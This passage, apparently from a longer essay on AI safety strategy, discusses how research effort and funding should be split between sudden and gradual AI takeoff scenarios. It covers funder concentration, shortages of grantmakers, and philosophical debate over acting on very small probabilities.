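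Specialists still need to consider how many others are working on each scenario. Suppose the ten units in the worked example are a thousand people working for a year. If only 100 of them work on the sudden jump, the next person does about twice as much good there as on the gradual case, so even someone half as productive on the sudden jump as on the gradual case should be willing to work on it. Once 650 people are working on the sudden jump, the next person does equal good in either place and should choose the work they do best. If all thousand people follow this argument and move at once, the number working on the sudden jump will overshoot 650.

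Disagreement can produce a reasonable division of effort without anyone planning it. Suppose half the field thinks a sudden jump has a 2% chance, and the other half thinks it has an 18% chance. With the original numbers, the first half should want to spend nothing on the jump and the second half everything. If they all follow their own beliefs, the jump gets five units, which is close to the best split for someone who averages the two estimates.

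This works only if the people in the field hold a fair range of views. Hanson complained that advocates on AI risk could get far more money than sceptics. If people who expect foom are more likely to enter the field, their share of it is weak evidence of how likely foom is. The bias could now be in the opposite direction, since people who work on today's language models may find it hard to believe that a different kind of AI will replace those models.

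Money is also much more concentrated than opinion. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders and estimates what most of them will give in 2026, including about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Those three account for roughly nine-tenths of the total, though the figures are best guesses and count some money twice. Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers decide independently, expects to give about $6 million.

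When one funder supplies more than half the money, its choices largely determine what the field works on. If its staff put the chance of a sudden jump at 2% and decline every proposal about it, researchers who put the chance at 18% may have nowhere else to apply. A funder of that size therefore has to consider which scenarios the whole field should cover. Smaller donors may do more good by funding work the largest one has left out than by adding to a budget of $1 billion.

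Coefficient Giving divides its effort to some extent. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, one team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others work on particular subjects and "hedge across different possible timelines". This again divides effort by date rather than by whether takeoff is sudden or gradual. The Next Web reported that Coefficient Giving expects to give about $2 billion across its worldviews in 2026, roughly half of it a grant to global health charities that it regards as a one-off increase.

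The organisation's spending on technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Some of this money prepares for the arrival of other donors. The organisation considers money that grantees receive today more valuable than money they receive in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Forethought advises funders to look towards 2035, which is compatible with this view if early grants build organisations that can use larger grants later.

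This growth is also evidence of how much help a gradual takeoff would attract later. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected most of that help to come from a worried public. The *AI safety funder bulletin* found that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors had long been involved, and that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. The bulletin doesn't cover what AI companies and governments themselves spend on safety. But if new supporters keep arriving slowly, later work in a gradual takeoff will be smaller than the guess of hundreds of times today's effort, which would weaken the case for concentrating on a sudden jump.

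A shortage of grantmakers and researchers may limit work on a neglected scenario more than a shortage of money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient Giving say they have received no good applications for many critical gaps. Filling those gaps takes strategy work and headhunting, which use far more staff time per dollar granted than choosing among proposals. The staff had closed an open call for proposals to make time for this work. If only one or two people in the world work on the kind of AI that might cause a jump, a funder can't build a portfolio of grants in that area just by setting money aside.

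### When a probability is too small to act on

Philosophers disagree about whether a scenario can be too unlikely to justify working on it, or whether even a one-in-a-billion chance deserves attention if the outcome matters enough.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% probability of working. Each further trade also multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like an excellent bargain. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for an enormously long life that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

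Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A theory is reckless if, for any certain good, it ranks even the tiniest chance of something sufficiently better above it. A theory is timid if a tiny fall in probability sometimes makes a gamble worse, however much the prize increases. The third option is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slightly lower probability, and such trades can be repeated until the probability is as small as you like. Unless the theory has the third feature, the final gamble must then be better than the certain good that was first traded away, which makes the theory reckless.

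The usual method of multiplying each outcome's value by its probability is reckless if value has no upper limit, because a one-in-a-billion chance beats a sure thing whenever the prize is more than a billion times as valuable. The method isn't reckless if value has a limit, because at some point a longer life or a larger civilisation adds almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that value has such a limit for many kinds of goods, and they are especially doubtful about suffering.

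Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues for accepting the reckless answer, which he calls fanaticism. Anyone who rejects it has to turn down trades that look attractive. They may also rank two gambles with the same structure differently, or let their choice depend on events in ancient Egypt that nobody can now affect. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, states the view for disasters as well as benefits. The version for disasters matters most for AI risk, and it holds that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

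*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* takes the opposite side and recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Otherwise, a person could give away everything they own for a series of gambles that almost certainly fail. But a fixed cut-off causes problems when many small chances add up. In a lottery with a hundred million tickets, each ticket's chance of winning may fall below the cut-off, yet one of them will win. A person could also push almost any scenario below the cut-off by dividing it finely enough, for instance by asking about a jump on one particular morning. Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, defends a way to decide which risks to ignore without a probability cut-off.

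The case for working on a 5% scenario doesn't depend on any of this. People wear seat belts to guard against much less likely events, and few would ignore a 5% chance of dying in an operation. In the worked example, the difference in later effort alone gives the first unit of work enough extra leverage to offset the low probability, so the argument holds even if the stakes in a sudden jump are no higher.

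If the scenario's probability is one in a billion, neglect alone can't justify a research programme on it. Suppose nobody would ever work on the scenario later, so that F is zero and early work there is as valuable as possible. With logarithmic returns, the best split still gives the scenario only about a ten-millionth of a unit. If a unit is a hundred people working for a year, that is little more than a minute of one person's time. Justifying a research programme would require the claim that far more is at stake in this scenario than in the others. Extinction in a sudden jump is no worse than extinction in a gradual takeoff, so the claim would have to rest on something else, such as an AI that could create astronomical numbers of happy or miserable lives in this scenario alone. The choice depends on whether Wilkinson is right only if the stakes differ in this way.

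Many cases fall between those two figures. Suppose a scenario has a probability of 0.1%, and later researchers would do only 0.05 units of work on it. The same formula then gives it about 0.06 units of work from today's field, or six people for a year. Hanson's small group with a small budget would be about the right size.

Nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of AI precisely enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion. Someone who puts the chance of a sudden capability jump at one in a billion is claiming to be almost certain about how undiscovered algorithms work. The chance that their reasoning contains a mistake is far higher than the figure they give. But the possibility of a mistake doesn't support any particular account of how the jump would happen, so it is a better reason to investigate the probability than to build defences against one imagined system.

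A single team's chance of making the difference can be tiny even in a fairly likely scenario. If a team would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points in a sudden jump, and the jump has a probability of 5%, the team has a 1 in 20,000 chance of changing the result. But the team is contributing to a larger effort. If the whole field could raise the chance of a good outcome in a sudden jump by ten percentage points, its work would have a 1 in 200 chance of changing the result, which is low but not extreme. If every team ignored the risk because its own contribution was small, the field would do nothing about a risk that its members could together noticeably reduce.
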